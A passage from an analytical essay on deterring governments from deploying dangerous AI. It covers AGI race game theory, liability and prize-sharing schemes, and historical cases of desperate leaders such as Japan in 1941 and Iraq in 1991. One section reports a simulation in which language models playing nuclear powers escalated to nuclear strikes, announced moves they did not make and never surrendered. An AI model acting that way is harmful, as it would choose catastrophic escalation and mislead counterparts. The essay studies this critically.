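| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 6 | −1 |
| Country accelerates | 3 | 1 |

If the rival is careful, accelerating adds 2 to a country's expected prize but brings a loss of 5, so the country does better by being careful too. In general, mutual restraint is stable when (0.5 − x)(A − B) < c. A large enough loss from misalignment therefore restrains both countries, which seems to contradict Tan.

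In the second column, however, c cancels out, as it does in Tan's model. If the rival accelerates, the country suffers c whatever it does, so accelerating is better by 2 however large c is. The two models differ on whether a country can count on being in the first column. Abraham and colleagues have both countries choose before the race begins, and they assume that mutual restraint avoids c altogether. Tan replies that he is describing a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted.

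Even in the RAND model, a high c only makes restraint possible, because mutual acceleration also remains stable when neither country gains by slowing down alone. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the countries would need a shared view of the risks and a way to verify each other's restraint. If the countries choose again each round until one succeeds, each country's threat to accelerate permanently can restrain the other even if c alone would not. That threat weakens if AGI is likely to arrive in the current round, since there may be no later rounds to carry it out. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation, whereas simpler versions lead to mutual sabotage.

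*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives reasons to doubt both of Tan's assumptions. It argues that no state is certain to race and that one state's restraint makes its rivals less likely to race. It also questions whether the winner would dominate everyone else, since a rival only slightly behind could steal the model weights or attack the data centres. It takes no position on what a state should do if it knows that its rival will race regardless, partly because human extinction may be much worse than a rival's supremacy.

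One party's restraint might not lead others to hold back, though. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies competing through a period of very rapid progress. In the model, the period lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule. If only one company holds back, the race doesn't slow, because each of the others still gains as much as before from going faster.

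In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued that no race to AGI had begun, because government investment was low and researchers moved freely between countries. That is harder to maintain now. Chen (2026) describes President Trump's view of the race in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Asked in September whether the AI industry should slow down, Trump answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. The Chinese experts in the article replied that no winner could escape the risks of AI. On Tan's account, both sides could agree about that and still race. It is unclear from Trump's remark what his government would do if China verifiably stopped.

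Roussel and colleagues go further than the RAND model by finding cases in which fear of the AI stops a state even though its rival is racing. In their model, a state that pauses to make its AI safe can still win, and the chance of catastrophe depends on how careful the winner was. Holding back therefore lowers the risk, so the harm a catastrophe would do now affects the state's choice. They assume that a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The thresholds below come from their formulas for a winner-takes-all race in which states have a fairly clear idea of what the technology requires.

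Two evenly matched states can both pause if each thinks losing control of the AI would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the ratio is at least 8.9, either would pause even while the other raced. For a laggard with a one in ten chance of winning an equal contest, the two thresholds are 3.7 and 16.8. A government that fears extinction might well have a ratio above all of these. But the laggard's restraint depends on a very slim hope of safety, because its chance of winning if it pauses while its rival races is only about 2 percent. In Tan's model, that chance is zero.

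### Governments that fear defeat as much as extinction

Tan's racers would be glad if nobody deployed, but other governments might take the risk even if their rivals held back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes that states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, argues that officials in an AI race could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It compares this reasoning to the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war.

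They contrast this with the first atomic bomb test, which some scientists on the project feared might ignite the atmosphere. When Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, Compton said three in a million. Calculations put the danger below that, and the test went ahead. A 10 percent risk of losing control would be more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats the argument and adds that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. Neither work offers a case of an official knowingly accepting a double-digit risk. The Cold War also gives only limited support, since the governments that followed the slogan never fought a nuclear war. Unlike a government about to lose a war, however, they could live with the existing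 situation.

Tan's payoffs can be adapted to such a government. Suppose its rivals have no AI to deploy, but the ruler expects to be overthrown and killed if he does nothing, a loss of R by his own reckoning. If he deploys an AI and it fails, he loses R and also suffers a further loss, E, for the deaths of everyone else. He deploys if

π(V + R) − I > (1 − π)E

With V = 10, R = 100, I = 1 and π = 0.2, a desperate ruler refrains from deploying the AI only if E is more than about 26. A ruler who cares only about himself has E = 0, and he fears an AI that could kill everyone no more than he fears the rebels. A ruler would not deploy it if the deaths of his family and nation mattered to him even a third as much as his own. The danger of the AI can therefore restrain a desperate ruler, but only if he values something beyond his own survival.

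Whether he holds back also depends on how dangerous he thinks the AI is. If he thinks it has an even chance of being aligned, he holds back only if E exceeds 108, which means caring slightly more about everyone else's death than about his own. A ruler with no other hope has a strong motive to believe more optimistic estimates of the chance that the AI is aligned.

This suggests that evidence about how likely the AI is to fail would help an enforcer more than further warnings about how bad failure would be. In Tan's original example, multiplying D by ten changes nothing, while lowering π from 0.2 to 0.02 raises the prize needed to justify deployment from 5 to 50. Discouraging deployment with such evidence is deterrence by denial, which still fails against a ruler with nothing to lose.

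### Liability and a shared prize

Unlike a danger that is the same for both states, a penalty that falls only on the leader would not cancel out. Tan proposes that a state or company put up a large sum before it deploys an AI, either in an account that an independent custodian controls or through a catastrophe bond. It would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The custodian has to hold the money in advance because nobody would be left to collect it after a real catastrophe.

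A liability of size P changes the leader's threshold to (I + (1 − π)P)/((1 − 2S)π). In the example with D = 100, a liability of 100 raises the threshold from 5 to 405, the point at which the leader expects to break even. Tan recommends a liability of twice D, or 200, which raises the threshold to 805. Ruin would harm both states, and doubling the liability makes the leader count the follower's loss as well as its own.

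Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks liability would work best against disasters that people survive, and that smaller sums would still help. Under his formula, the leader pays only if the AI proves to be misaligned, and a liability of 10 raises the threshold to 45. In his text, however, the leader forfeits the money for any uncertified deployment. Under that stricter rule, the same liability raises the threshold to 55.

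That figure assumes a leader who expects to get the deposit back if he obeys. Like any other punishment, liability stops working on an actor who expects to lose everything anyway. Suppose a ruler is losing a war and thinks he has a 3 percent chance of still being in power to reclaim his deposit of 10. That deposit is worth only 0.3 to him, so he deploys once the prize passes 6.5, not much above the threshold of 5 without liability. Tan acknowledges that a leader who would otherwise lose everything may regard forfeiture as "a rational price to pay".

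A government that has spent its reserves on a war may also have nothing to deposit. Other states could refuse it compute until it paid, but then the refusal would be restraining it, rather than the deposit. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects more broadly that Tan's remedies need an authority able to coerce states, and that none exists. Kapelko's alternative is a voluntary broker that helps AI developers share data and compute, charges them a fee and spends it on alignment research. If that research makes AI safer without also making it more capable, the suicide region eventually closes. But because the scheme is voluntary, it cannot restrain a government that stays out of it.

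Tan's other remedy is to share the prize, through a treaty that gives the follower part of what the leader gains from AI. This weakens his second assumption, that second place is worth nothing. Sharing has to be close to equal before it does much:

| Follower's share (S) | Prize at which a state deploys |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 25% | 10 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 49% | 250 |
| 49.7% | about 805 |

The last row gives the share that closes the suicide region when D is 100. If that share is exactly half, no prize is large enough to make a state hurry, since it would do as well by letting its rival pay for the deployment. Gan's model of AI companies also suggests that much of the extra risk from racing comes from the contest for the prize. Removing the contest closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and following a common rule if racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of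 catastrophe, and 69 percent of the gap if that chance is 25 percent.

Sharing a future AI's profits suits a desperate government better than liability does, because it gives the government more to gain by obeying. But the government would have to believe that the winner will still pay once no one is strong enough to force it to. It would also have to survive long enough to collect, and future profits won't help it stop an invasion that has already reached the capital.

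Tan wants to combine sharing with inspections. As long as inspectors can confirm that a rival is far from deploying, a state has no need to hurry and can judge the AI on its actual risks. But a report that the rival is close could push a state that is behind to deploy an unsafe AI of its own to avoid being dominated, unless it already trusts the promise of a share.

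## Judging whether an actor really has nothing left to lose

The formula is only as accurate as its estimate of the ruler's baseline. In the 1980s the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued that leaders often start international crises because they are in trouble, and that deterrence theory had largely ignored this. If they are right, a rule-maker should expect threats to fail fairly often. Critics replied that Lebow and Stein had looked mainly at cases where threats had failed.

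### Need and opportunity

Lebow and Stein distinguished two reasons for challenging an opponent. A leader acts from opportunity when he sees a chance to gain something, and a believable threat should stop him by convincing him that he would lose more than he gained. He acts from need when he is trying to avoid a loss he expects if he does nothing. Lebow's evidence came from ten failures of deterrence between 1898 and 1973. Many of the leaders were under severe pressure at home or abroad, and some went ahead even though the other side was stronger and plainly willing to fight.

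Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 is one of the clearest examples. Egyptian leaders knew Israel had the stronger army, and they expected heavy losses. But President Sadat thought Israel would only get stronger if he waited. He and his colleagues also feared that better relations between the superpowers would soon rule out a war to recover Sinai, and that unrest at home would keep growing until Egypt made up for its 1967 defeat. They planned a limited attack and hoped outside powers would impose a ceasefire before Israel could reverse it.

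Egypt still had something to lose, however. It planned a limited war partly because it could not survive an unlimited one. Need in Lebow and Stein's sense covers any leader who finds the existing situation intolerable, and many such leaders could still end up much worse off. A bigger or more certain threat might stop some of them.

A threat can also fail by making its target feel a greater need to act. In October 1961 American officials let Moscow know that they had discovered how few long-range missiles it had, hoping to make the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, more cautious. A year later he put missiles in Cuba. Soviet officials who met their former American opponents in 1987 said that he had wanted to make up for this inferiority and to protect Cuba from an invasion he thought was coming, though they disagreed about which mattered more. On this account, the American warning helped convince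 him that a challenge was necessary.

*Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (Achen and Snidal, 1989) defended the older theory on two grounds. It argued that case studies of failed deterrence are a biased test, and that the theory already allows for need because it says deterrence works only if an attack is worth less to the challenger than the existing situation. A leader who attacks because his situation is unbearable therefore fits the theory. Lebow answered that the theory offers no way to weigh honour, domestic politics and military weakness against one another, an objection that also applies to the formula used here.

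The two sides also counted successes very differently. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett found that threats had worked in 34 of 58 crises in which a state tried to protect another country from attack. Lebow and Stein accepted only ten of those crises as genuine tests and found at most two successes. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) offers an explanation that could hold even if neither side misread the history. A challenger considers how likely the defender is to fight before deciding whether to start a crisis. If the defender is obviously willing, only a strongly motivated challenger will start one. The most believable threats in a crisis therefore tend to be made against the challengers who are hardest to stop. Lebow and Stein discarded cases where the threats looked weak, which left them with a larger share of these challengers.

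Invented numbers show how large this effect could be for a rule on AI. Suppose 100 governments live under the rule and ten of them are desperate. If nine of those ten break it, along with one in twenty of the rest, there will be about 14 violators, two thirds of them desperate. Someone who studied only the violators would conclude that threats rarely work, even though about 85 of the 90 governments that were not desperate had obeyed. An analyst should therefore start by assuming that a government is deterrable, and become less confident of this once the government has ignored a clear and believable warning.

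### Four questions, in order

An analyst can then test that assumption against the particular government by asking:

1. What does the actor expect to happen if they obey?
2. How certain is that outcome, and how soon will it come?
3. What could a threat still take from them?
4. Does the actor see all this as outsiders do?

A government's baseline, meaning what it expects to face if it obeys, must account for the enforcers' own actions. It includes sanctions that will continue after the government obeys, but not those that will end, provided the government believes the promise to lift them.

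Few rulers are sure of their fate, and how likely they think they are to be overthrown affects how easily they can be deterred. Suppose a ruler values keeping power at 0.8 and losing it at 0. If he thinks he has an even chance of being overthrown, his baseline is roughly 0.4, and certain punishment would deter him from any gamble with less than a 40 percent chance of success. If he thinks the chance of overthrow is nine in ten, his baseline is 0.08, and the threshold falls to 8 percent. Outsiders might think he is doomed in either case.

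A ruler who expects to fall in three years still has three years of power to lose. He also has a reason to wait, because he can obey the rule now and break it later if things get worse. That reason disappears if he expects to lose the means of breaking the rule before then.

Answering the third question requires knowing who makes the decision and what they care about, since generals, ministers and the ruler may have different floors. The fourth is the hardest to answer, because leaders who feel they have to act tend to persuade themselves that acting will work. In 1969, for example, Egypt began a limited war along the Suez Canal, expecting Israel to keep it limited, but Israel bombed targets deep inside Egypt. Such a leader can look desperate from outside, but he may have plenty to lose and believe he will not lose it. The remedy is better evidence about his chances, which would do little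 for a ruler with a baseline of zero.

### Japan in 1941

In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, from which they could reach British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The United States responded by freezing Japanese assets, and the freeze soon became a complete oil embargo. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) reports that Japan imported 90 percent of its oil, and that at least three quarters of those imports came from the United States. Japan had enough oil in stock for 18 to 24 months of normal use, and less if it fought a major campaign. Together with British and Dutch measures, the freeze cut Japan's foreign trade by between half and three quarters.

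To get the embargo lifted, Japan would have had to leave Indochina and China and abandon its alliance with Germany and Italy. Its leaders feared that the Americans would then demand Manchuria, and perhaps Korea. Their baseline was therefore losing most of their empire and remaining dependent on a hostile supplier.

They also thought they were running out of time. The director of Japan's planning board told a conference held before the emperor that liquid fuel stocks would run out by the following June or July, even with strict controls on civilian use. In late 1941 the Japanese navy had 70 percent of the American navy's tonnage, and its planners expected that figure to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. Noguchi (2007) argues in *Theory of Power Shifts and the Pacific War* that only such a shift in power can explain why the war began when it did.

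Japan faced the threat of war with a country that had about ten times its industrial capacity. In 1941 Japan built 3,200 combat aircraft and the United States built 1,400, but in 1944 Japan built 8,300 and the United States built 37,500. President Roosevelt never explicitly threatened war, but he kept the fleet at Hawaii and sent long-range bombers to the Philippines, and Japanese leaders concluded that he would fight if they seized the British and Dutch colonies. They may have been too sure of this, because, as Record points out, Roosevelt had no obvious way to persuade Congress to go to war for European colonies. Deterrence failed even though Japanese leaders believed the threat.

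Japan attacked in December 1941. Three months earlier the navy's chief of staff, Admiral Osami Nagano, had said that Japan faced "national ruin whether it decides to fight the United States or submit". Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, had predicted in 1940 that Tokyo would burn to the ground three times. But Japan's leaders hoped that a costly advance from island to island would wear down the Americans' will to fight. In a 1988 study that Record quotes, the political scientist Scott Sagan described these decisions as "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives" rather than a rush to suicide.

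To an outsider, Japan still had a great deal to lose. If it had given way, it would have lost its empire but its cities would have been left standing. Its leaders, however, thought losing great-power status was almost as bad as a ruinous war, so the prospect of such a war did little to deter them. Dean Acheson, then an American assistant secretary of state, believed that no rational Japanese could expect an attack to bring anything but disaster. The attack did bring disaster, but Acheson had not considered how bad the alternative seemed to Japan's leaders.

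The U.S. government had plenty of information about Japan. It had broken Japan's main diplomatic code in 1940, and in early November 1941 Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, warned that Japan might risk national suicide rather than yield to foreign pressure. Officials who had already decided how a rational government would act could explain such warnings away.

Need is only part of the explanation, though. Japan's leaders approved the move south on 2 July, before the oil embargo, and accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States. American sanctions on metals and other goods were already hurting Japan, and its leaders feared worse. But they also wanted to expand their empire, and neither the British nor the Dutch could defend their colonies. The embargo then made the expansion seem urgent.

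Historians disagree about whether Washington intended this. Record thinks Roosevelt wanted to keep some oil flowing so that he could tighten the supply when he chose, and that officials including Acheson stopped it altogether by refusing the necessary permits. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy dating from soon after the First World War. Either way, the embargo lowered Japan's baseline while leaving it enough oil to start a war. Cutting off supplies to an actor who still has a stockpile creates a deadline for that actor. Admiral Nomura, Japan's ambassador in Washington, proposed that both sides return to the situation before July, which would have removed the deadline, but the Americans did not agree.

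### Germany in 1944 and 1945

In January 1943 Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender. By late 1944 Germany was losing on every front, and Hitler could expect to be tried and executed if he surrendered, so he had almost nothing more to lose from a threat to his life. Other Germans had less reason to think they would not survive defeat, because Roosevelt and Churchill had said they did not mean to destroy the German people.

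Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, welcomed the Allied demand because it helped him persuade Germans that they had no future after defeat. General Eisenhower, the Allied commander in western Europe, warned in November 1944 that this propaganda was working and helping to keep the Germans fighting. Historians also attribute to him the remark that a man who has to choose between the scaffold and charging twenty bayonets might as well charge.

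Germany fought on until May 1945, but it is uncertain how far the demand prolonged the war. Hitler might have refused any terms the Allies offered, and his regime executed soldiers who tried to give up. Still, differences between the two fronts suggest that the treatment soldiers expected after surrender mattered. In April 1945 around 300,000 German soldiers surrendered to the Americans in the Ruhr. In the east many units kept fighting, partly so that soldiers and civilians could escape to the west before the Soviet army reached them. Soldiers on both fronts served the same government and faced the same demand, but those in the west expected much better treatment in captivity.

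Germany also had about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies did not possess, but never used it in battle. This is surprising if its leader had nothing left to lose. One explanation is that Germany feared retaliation. The Allies had large stocks of older poison gases and controlled the air over German cities, and a chemist had told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably knew how to make nerve agents too. If this fear is why Germany held back, the threat of punishment still deterred its leadership in the last months of the war, even though bombing had already destroyed much of what the Allies could threaten.

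The other main explanation is that tabun would not have saved Germany. The army lacked protective equipment and depended on horses, and by 1945 it was fighting among its own civilians with too few aircraft to deliver gas effectively. In the formula, the chance of rescue was close to zero, so even a very low baseline would have made the attempt unattractive. Some historians add that Hitler disliked gas because a British gas attack had injured him in 1918, but that did not stop him from using it to murder people in the camps.

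Hitler's subordinates may also have held back Germany's nerve agents. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, testified at Nuremberg that associates of Goebbels had talked of using them and that sensible army officers thought the idea insane. He also said he had stopped production, but he faced a possible death sentence and had a strong motive to exaggerate his part.

These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not show which mattered most. Because the weapon he gave up offered him so little, the case is weak evidence that punishment can deter a ruler facing certain ruin. A government that believed an AI could win the war for it would be much more tempted to use it.

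### Iraq in 1991

Washington had promised that the war would stop once Kuwait was liberated, an outcome Saddam Hussein could accept. In Geneva on 9 January 1991, the American secretary of state, James Baker, told Iraq's foreign minister that the United States would aim to remove the regime if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Saddam could therefore lose most of what he valued by using them.

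Saddam held back his chemical weapons, but he ignored another warning in President Bush's letter, against destroying Kuwait's oilfields. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. Saddam may have judged that the Americans would overthrow him for gassing their soldiers but not for burning oil. If so, both decisions fit the theory.

His restraint may also have had other causes. The coalition's soldiers had protective equipment, its aircraft had disrupted Iraqi communications, and the ground war lasted only 100 hours. Saddam himself believed that his own weapons had deterred the coalition from going beyond Kuwait, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion.

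Iraqi tapes and documents that American forces captured in 2003 show Saddam Hussein had prepared for a worse war. In a recording from January 1991, he told his advisers to make sure the men who would fire chemical and biological weapons had them, so that they could attack as soon as he gave the order. He named Saudi and Israeli cities as targets. Iraqi officials had told United Nations inspectors in 1995 that commanders had advance authority to launch missiles with these warheads if nuclear weapons hit Baghdad.

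These preparations suggest that Saddam's restraint depended on his regime surviving. They do not prove that he would have used the weapons against an ordinary army advancing on the capital, because the officials described authority to use them in response to a nuclear attack. The 2003 invasion threatened the regime's existence, but it did not settle the matter because Iraq no longer had usable stocks.

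Anyone enforcing a rule on AI should consider that a government may be deterrable only until it is attacked. If a violator's data centres were struck, its ruler could see the strike as the start of a war to overthrow him. He would then think he had little left to lose, and the threat that had kept him from handing power to an AI would do little to deter him.

### Language models facing defeat

Historians cannot rerun 1941 with a larger oil reserve to see what changes. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a simulation whose games can at least be compared. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The actions ranged from complete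 surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and the side that escalated further generally gained territory.

Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included both threats and strikes. The figure fell to 18 percent at the level where models used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering in any game; at most, models reduced the violence.

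The models did play differently when defeat loomed, GPT-5.2 most of all. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a fixed deadline in the scenario. Payne scored escalation on a scale where 125 meant nuclear signalling, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent. Claude usually peaked at about 850 in both kinds of game, and its win rate fell from 100 percent without a deadline to 33 percent with one.

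GPT-5.2's opponents relied on its earlier restraint to predict what it would do when restraint meant certain defeat, a mistake human analysts could make too. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with two turns left. Claude took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

GPT-5.2 still showed some restraint. It never chose all-out nuclear war, but it reached that level twice when random accidents in the simulation made its actions more extreme than it had intended. One of these actions was a campaign of tactical strikes that GPT-5.2 described as limited to military targets. Gemini deliberately chose the only other all-out war.

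These results are weak evidence about human leaders. The sample is small, and the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. The prompts were also leading. They described one of the leaders as highly tolerant of risk, and some included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again.

A deeper problem is that the game's rules create much of the desperation. Territory decides who wins at the deadline, so a model that is about to lose can't be made worse off under the scoring. A real leader who loses a province still has a capital, a family and perhaps a chance of recovery. The model also has no life of its own at stake, and Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Like the historical counts, the 25 percent figure covers only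 what happened after someone had taken nuclear action, and leaves out the challenges that fear of such action prevented.

### Two ways to be wrong

An analyst can mistake a deterrable government for a desperate one, or make the opposite mistake. The first mistake can lead enforcers to give up a threat that would have worked or to make unnecessary concessions. It also rewards governments for pretending to be desperate. Worst of all, it can lead enforcers to attack, which makes the government as desperate as they assumed. If the coalition in 1991 had assumed that Saddam would use chemical weapons whatever it did, it might have decided to remove him first, and so given him more reason to use them.

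American officials made the opposite mistake in 1941, when they expected pressure to restrain Japan, whose government feared giving way more than losing a war. Sanctions can even make a deterrable government desperate, if it expects them to continue whether or not it obeys and they leave it so badly off that gambling on an AI to rescue it looks better than obeying.

Outward behaviour, such as continuing to negotiate, is an unreliable guide to whether a government believes it has a future. Japan was negotiating in November 1941 while ships for the attack on Pearl Harbor were leaving port, and it had privately set a deadline of 30 November for diplomacy to succeed. Evidence about such deadlines, and about what leaders expect to happen once they pass, is more useful than the tone of the talks.

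When the evidence doesn't settle whether an actor is desperate, the harm each response could do matters as much as the odds. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one in five chance that a government is desperate. That may be enough to justify denying it chips and assuring it that it will be safe if it obeys, since neither measure does much harm if the government turns out to be deterrable. It is a much weaker case for bombing its data centres, because in the other four cases out of five the threat might have worked, and the bombing could leave the government with nothing to lose.

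## Leaving a desperate actor something to lose

A threat that fails against a desperate government may work once that government has something to lose. When punishment is certain, a ruler with a baseline of 0.03 needs only a 3 percent chance of rescue to break the rule, but raising his baseline to 0.3 increases the chance he needs to 30 percent. Other states can raise it by holding some penalties in reserve, giving him a safe way out of power, or convincing him that they will leave his government alone if it obeys.

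### Graded penalties

In 1764 the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued that if the law punishes a lesser and a greater crime equally, people have no reason to stop at the lesser one. The economist George Stigler later used the term marginal deterrence for keeping a heavier penalty in reserve, so that someone who has already offended still has a reason not to do worse. In a 1970 article he observed that a thief who will lose his hand for taking five dollars may as well take five thousand.

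Stigler was replying to another economist, Gary Becker. As Iyengar explains in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (2008), Becker's model implied that every crime should carry the heaviest possible penalty and a low chance of enforcement, because that deters the most crime for the money spent. Stigler objected that such a system influences whether people offend but not how badly.

Between 1993 and 1995, 24 American states ran something close to a test of this when they passed "three strikes" laws, most of which called for at least 25 years in prison on a third conviction for a serious violent crime. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, reasoned that a robber with two strikes would face nearly the same sentence for robbery as for murder, and might therefore kill a witness who could identify him. Even rare killings of this kind could matter, because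 there were only about six murders for every thousand other violent crimes. One extra killing per thousand such crimes would raise the homicide rate by roughly 17 percent.

They compared all 50 states from 1970 to 1998, allowing for differences in age structure, the economy and prison population. The laws were associated with 10 to 12 percent more homicides in the short run and 23 to 29 percent more in the long run. Other crimes hardly changed, which fits the explanation about witnesses. The long-run figure is an extrapolation, because the oldest laws had been in force for only about five years when the data ended. Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis (2002) repeated the test on cities in *Unintended Consequences of Politically Popular Sentencing Policy*. According to ScienceBlog's *Criminology & Public Policy Study*, they found short-term increases of 13 to 14 percent and long-term increases of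 16 to 24 percent across 188 cities.

The laws may not have caused all of this. Most of the 24 states hardly used them. California, which used its law far more than any other state, had the smallest rise in homicides, or a slight fall in one version of the analysis. Marvell and Moody suggest that criminals elsewhere overestimated their risk, while in California deterrence and imprisonment offset the extra murders. That is possible, but one would expect the effect to be strongest where the law was harshest. Homicides were also already rising faster in the three-strikes states before the laws took effect. Marvell and Moody also acknowledge the legal scholar Steven Shavell's point that killing a witness may make capture more likely, since the police put more effort into murders than into robberies.

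Iyengar's study of California has a sharper design because it compares offenders who had committed the same crimes in a different order. Suppose two men have each committed one burglary and one theft. Burglary counts as a first strike, and every felony after it counts as another. The man who stole first has one strike, so a new felony would be his second. The man who burgled first has two, so the same felony would be his third and would carry a sentence of at least 25 years. Before the law took effect in 1994, both would have faced similar sentences, so a change after 1994 in the gap in offending between such men is probably due to the law.

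California's three-strikes law reduced reoffending by about 20 percent among people facing a second strike and 28 percent among those facing a third. But people facing a third strike who did reoffend were 9 percentage points more likely to commit a violent crime. They turned from burglary towards robbery, which pays better and no longer carried a heavier sentence for them. Murder became a smaller share of their crimes, which Iyengar attributes to the fact that it could still bring the death penalty. These findings support Stigler's idea that worse crimes need heavier penalties, but the fall in murder's share counts against the theory that Californian robbers were killing witnesses.

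Violent crime still fell overall. Iyengar estimates that the law prevented 74,000 violent crimes a year by keeping people out of crime and added 21,000 by making the remaining offenders more violent. She concedes that non-violent offenders may be easier to deter, in which case the violent share would rise without anyone becoming more violent. But she also found that rape charges came with burglary or theft charges more often after the law, which suggests that some burglars changed their behaviour.

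An AI treaty involves the same choice between deterring the first offence and deterring worse ones. Suppose a ruler with a baseline of 0.5 is considering secretly training a forbidden model, and could later give it control of his weapons. Enforcers are certain to punish both steps, and the penalty for the second takes him to the floor. The table shows the minimum chance of success that would make each step worthwhile as a separate gamble.

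| Where the penalty for training leaves him | Chance needed to justify training | Chance needed to justify handing over control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 47% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 30% |

The heavy first penalty is better at stopping him from training the model. But once he has trained it, almost nothing discourages him from handing over control, which is the step more likely to end in catastrophe. The lighter penalty deters him somewhat less at the start but leaves him with much more to lose later.

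Many governments likely to gamble on an AI will already be under sanctions for something else, such as a nuclear programme or a war. If those sanctions include every penalty short of an attack, none is left for breaking a new rule on AI. Enforcers would have to lift some sanctions before they could threaten to reimpose them.

Harsh penalties can also push crime elsewhere. Iyengar found that Californian offenders with two strikes became more likely to commit their next crime in another state, most often Nevada or Arizona. If many countries have not joined a treaty, AI projects could move to those countries in the same way.

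### A way out for the ruler

In 1979, as Ugandan rebels and the Tanzanian army marched on Kampala, the dictator Idi Amin fled the country, and he lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia until he died. In 2011, Muammar Gaddafi faced rebels advancing on Tripoli. Several states offered him sanctuary, but he stayed and fought until his enemies killed him.

In *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, Krcmaric (2018) argues that the law changed between the two cases. In 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former ruler. It was the first time a foreign state had detained a former leader for international human rights crimes. That same year, governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court. A ruler who had presided over atrocities could no longer be sure that exile would keep him out of prison.

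The published study, *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018), compares rulers responsible for atrocities with other rulers. Before 1998 the two groups went into exile at nearly the same rate. Since then, rulers responsible for atrocities have been about six times less likely to do so. An earlier draft, *The Price of Justice* (2014), covers 1960 to 2010 and holds a ruler responsible if his state deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians from one group in a sustained campaign. The draft also finds that civil wars have lasted longer under such rulers since 1998, but not before then.

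Exile solves a problem of trust. Rebels can promise to spare a ruler if he steps down, but he can't hold them to it afterward. If he moves abroad, he is out of their reach but depends on his host, who has little reason to endure much pressure on his behalf. Charles Taylor of Liberia gave up power in 2003 in return for refuge in Nigeria, whose president said he would not hand Taylor over to an international court. President Bush later refused to meet the Nigerian president until Nigeria gave Taylor up. Nigeria did so in 2006, and a court sentenced Taylor to 50 years in prison.

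Few leaders flee in any year, so the sixfold difference probably rests on a small number of cases. Comparing guilty rulers with others does control for changes that affected all rulers, such as a general shortage of hosts. But it cannot show what any individual ruler was thinking, and Gaddafi might have fought on even with a reliable offer of exile.

The obvious objection to amnesty is that it rewards the guilty. It may also encourage new crimes, because rulers who expect a comfortable retirement have less reason to avoid atrocities. Krcmaric accepts this. He argues that the threat of prosecution both deters massacres and prolongs wars because a ruler's conduct decides whether he can leave safely. The Foreign Service Journal (2021), reviewing his book, held that nobody should have to sacrifice accountability to avoid prolonging wars. Exile may also solve less than it seems to. Justice in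 Conflict's *Before you go Supporting Exile for Gaddafi, Beware of What You Assume* (2011) asked what guarantee Libyans had that the rebels would not commit atrocities of their own. An enforcer should likewise ask who will control the data centres after a ruler leaves, and whether that person will be any less desperate.

An offer of exile can deter a ruler from using an AI even if he doesn't fully believe it. Suppose he expects rebels to hang him, safe exile would be worth 0.3 to him, and betrayal by his host would be worth 0. If he thinks the host has a one in five chance of keeping its word, the offer is worth 0.06. That outweighs an AI with a 5 percent chance of saving him, provided punishment for using it is certain. If the chance of punishment is only 50 percent, he would need to put the host's chance of keeping its word at about one in three.

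The amnesty could also cover only what the ruler has already done, and lapse if he gives an AI control of his weapons. He would then have a reason to hold back when his restraint matters most. Such an offer would still weaken the deterrent against massacres, because other rulers would see that they could get amnesty by building a dangerous enough AI programme.

### Promising to spare those who obey

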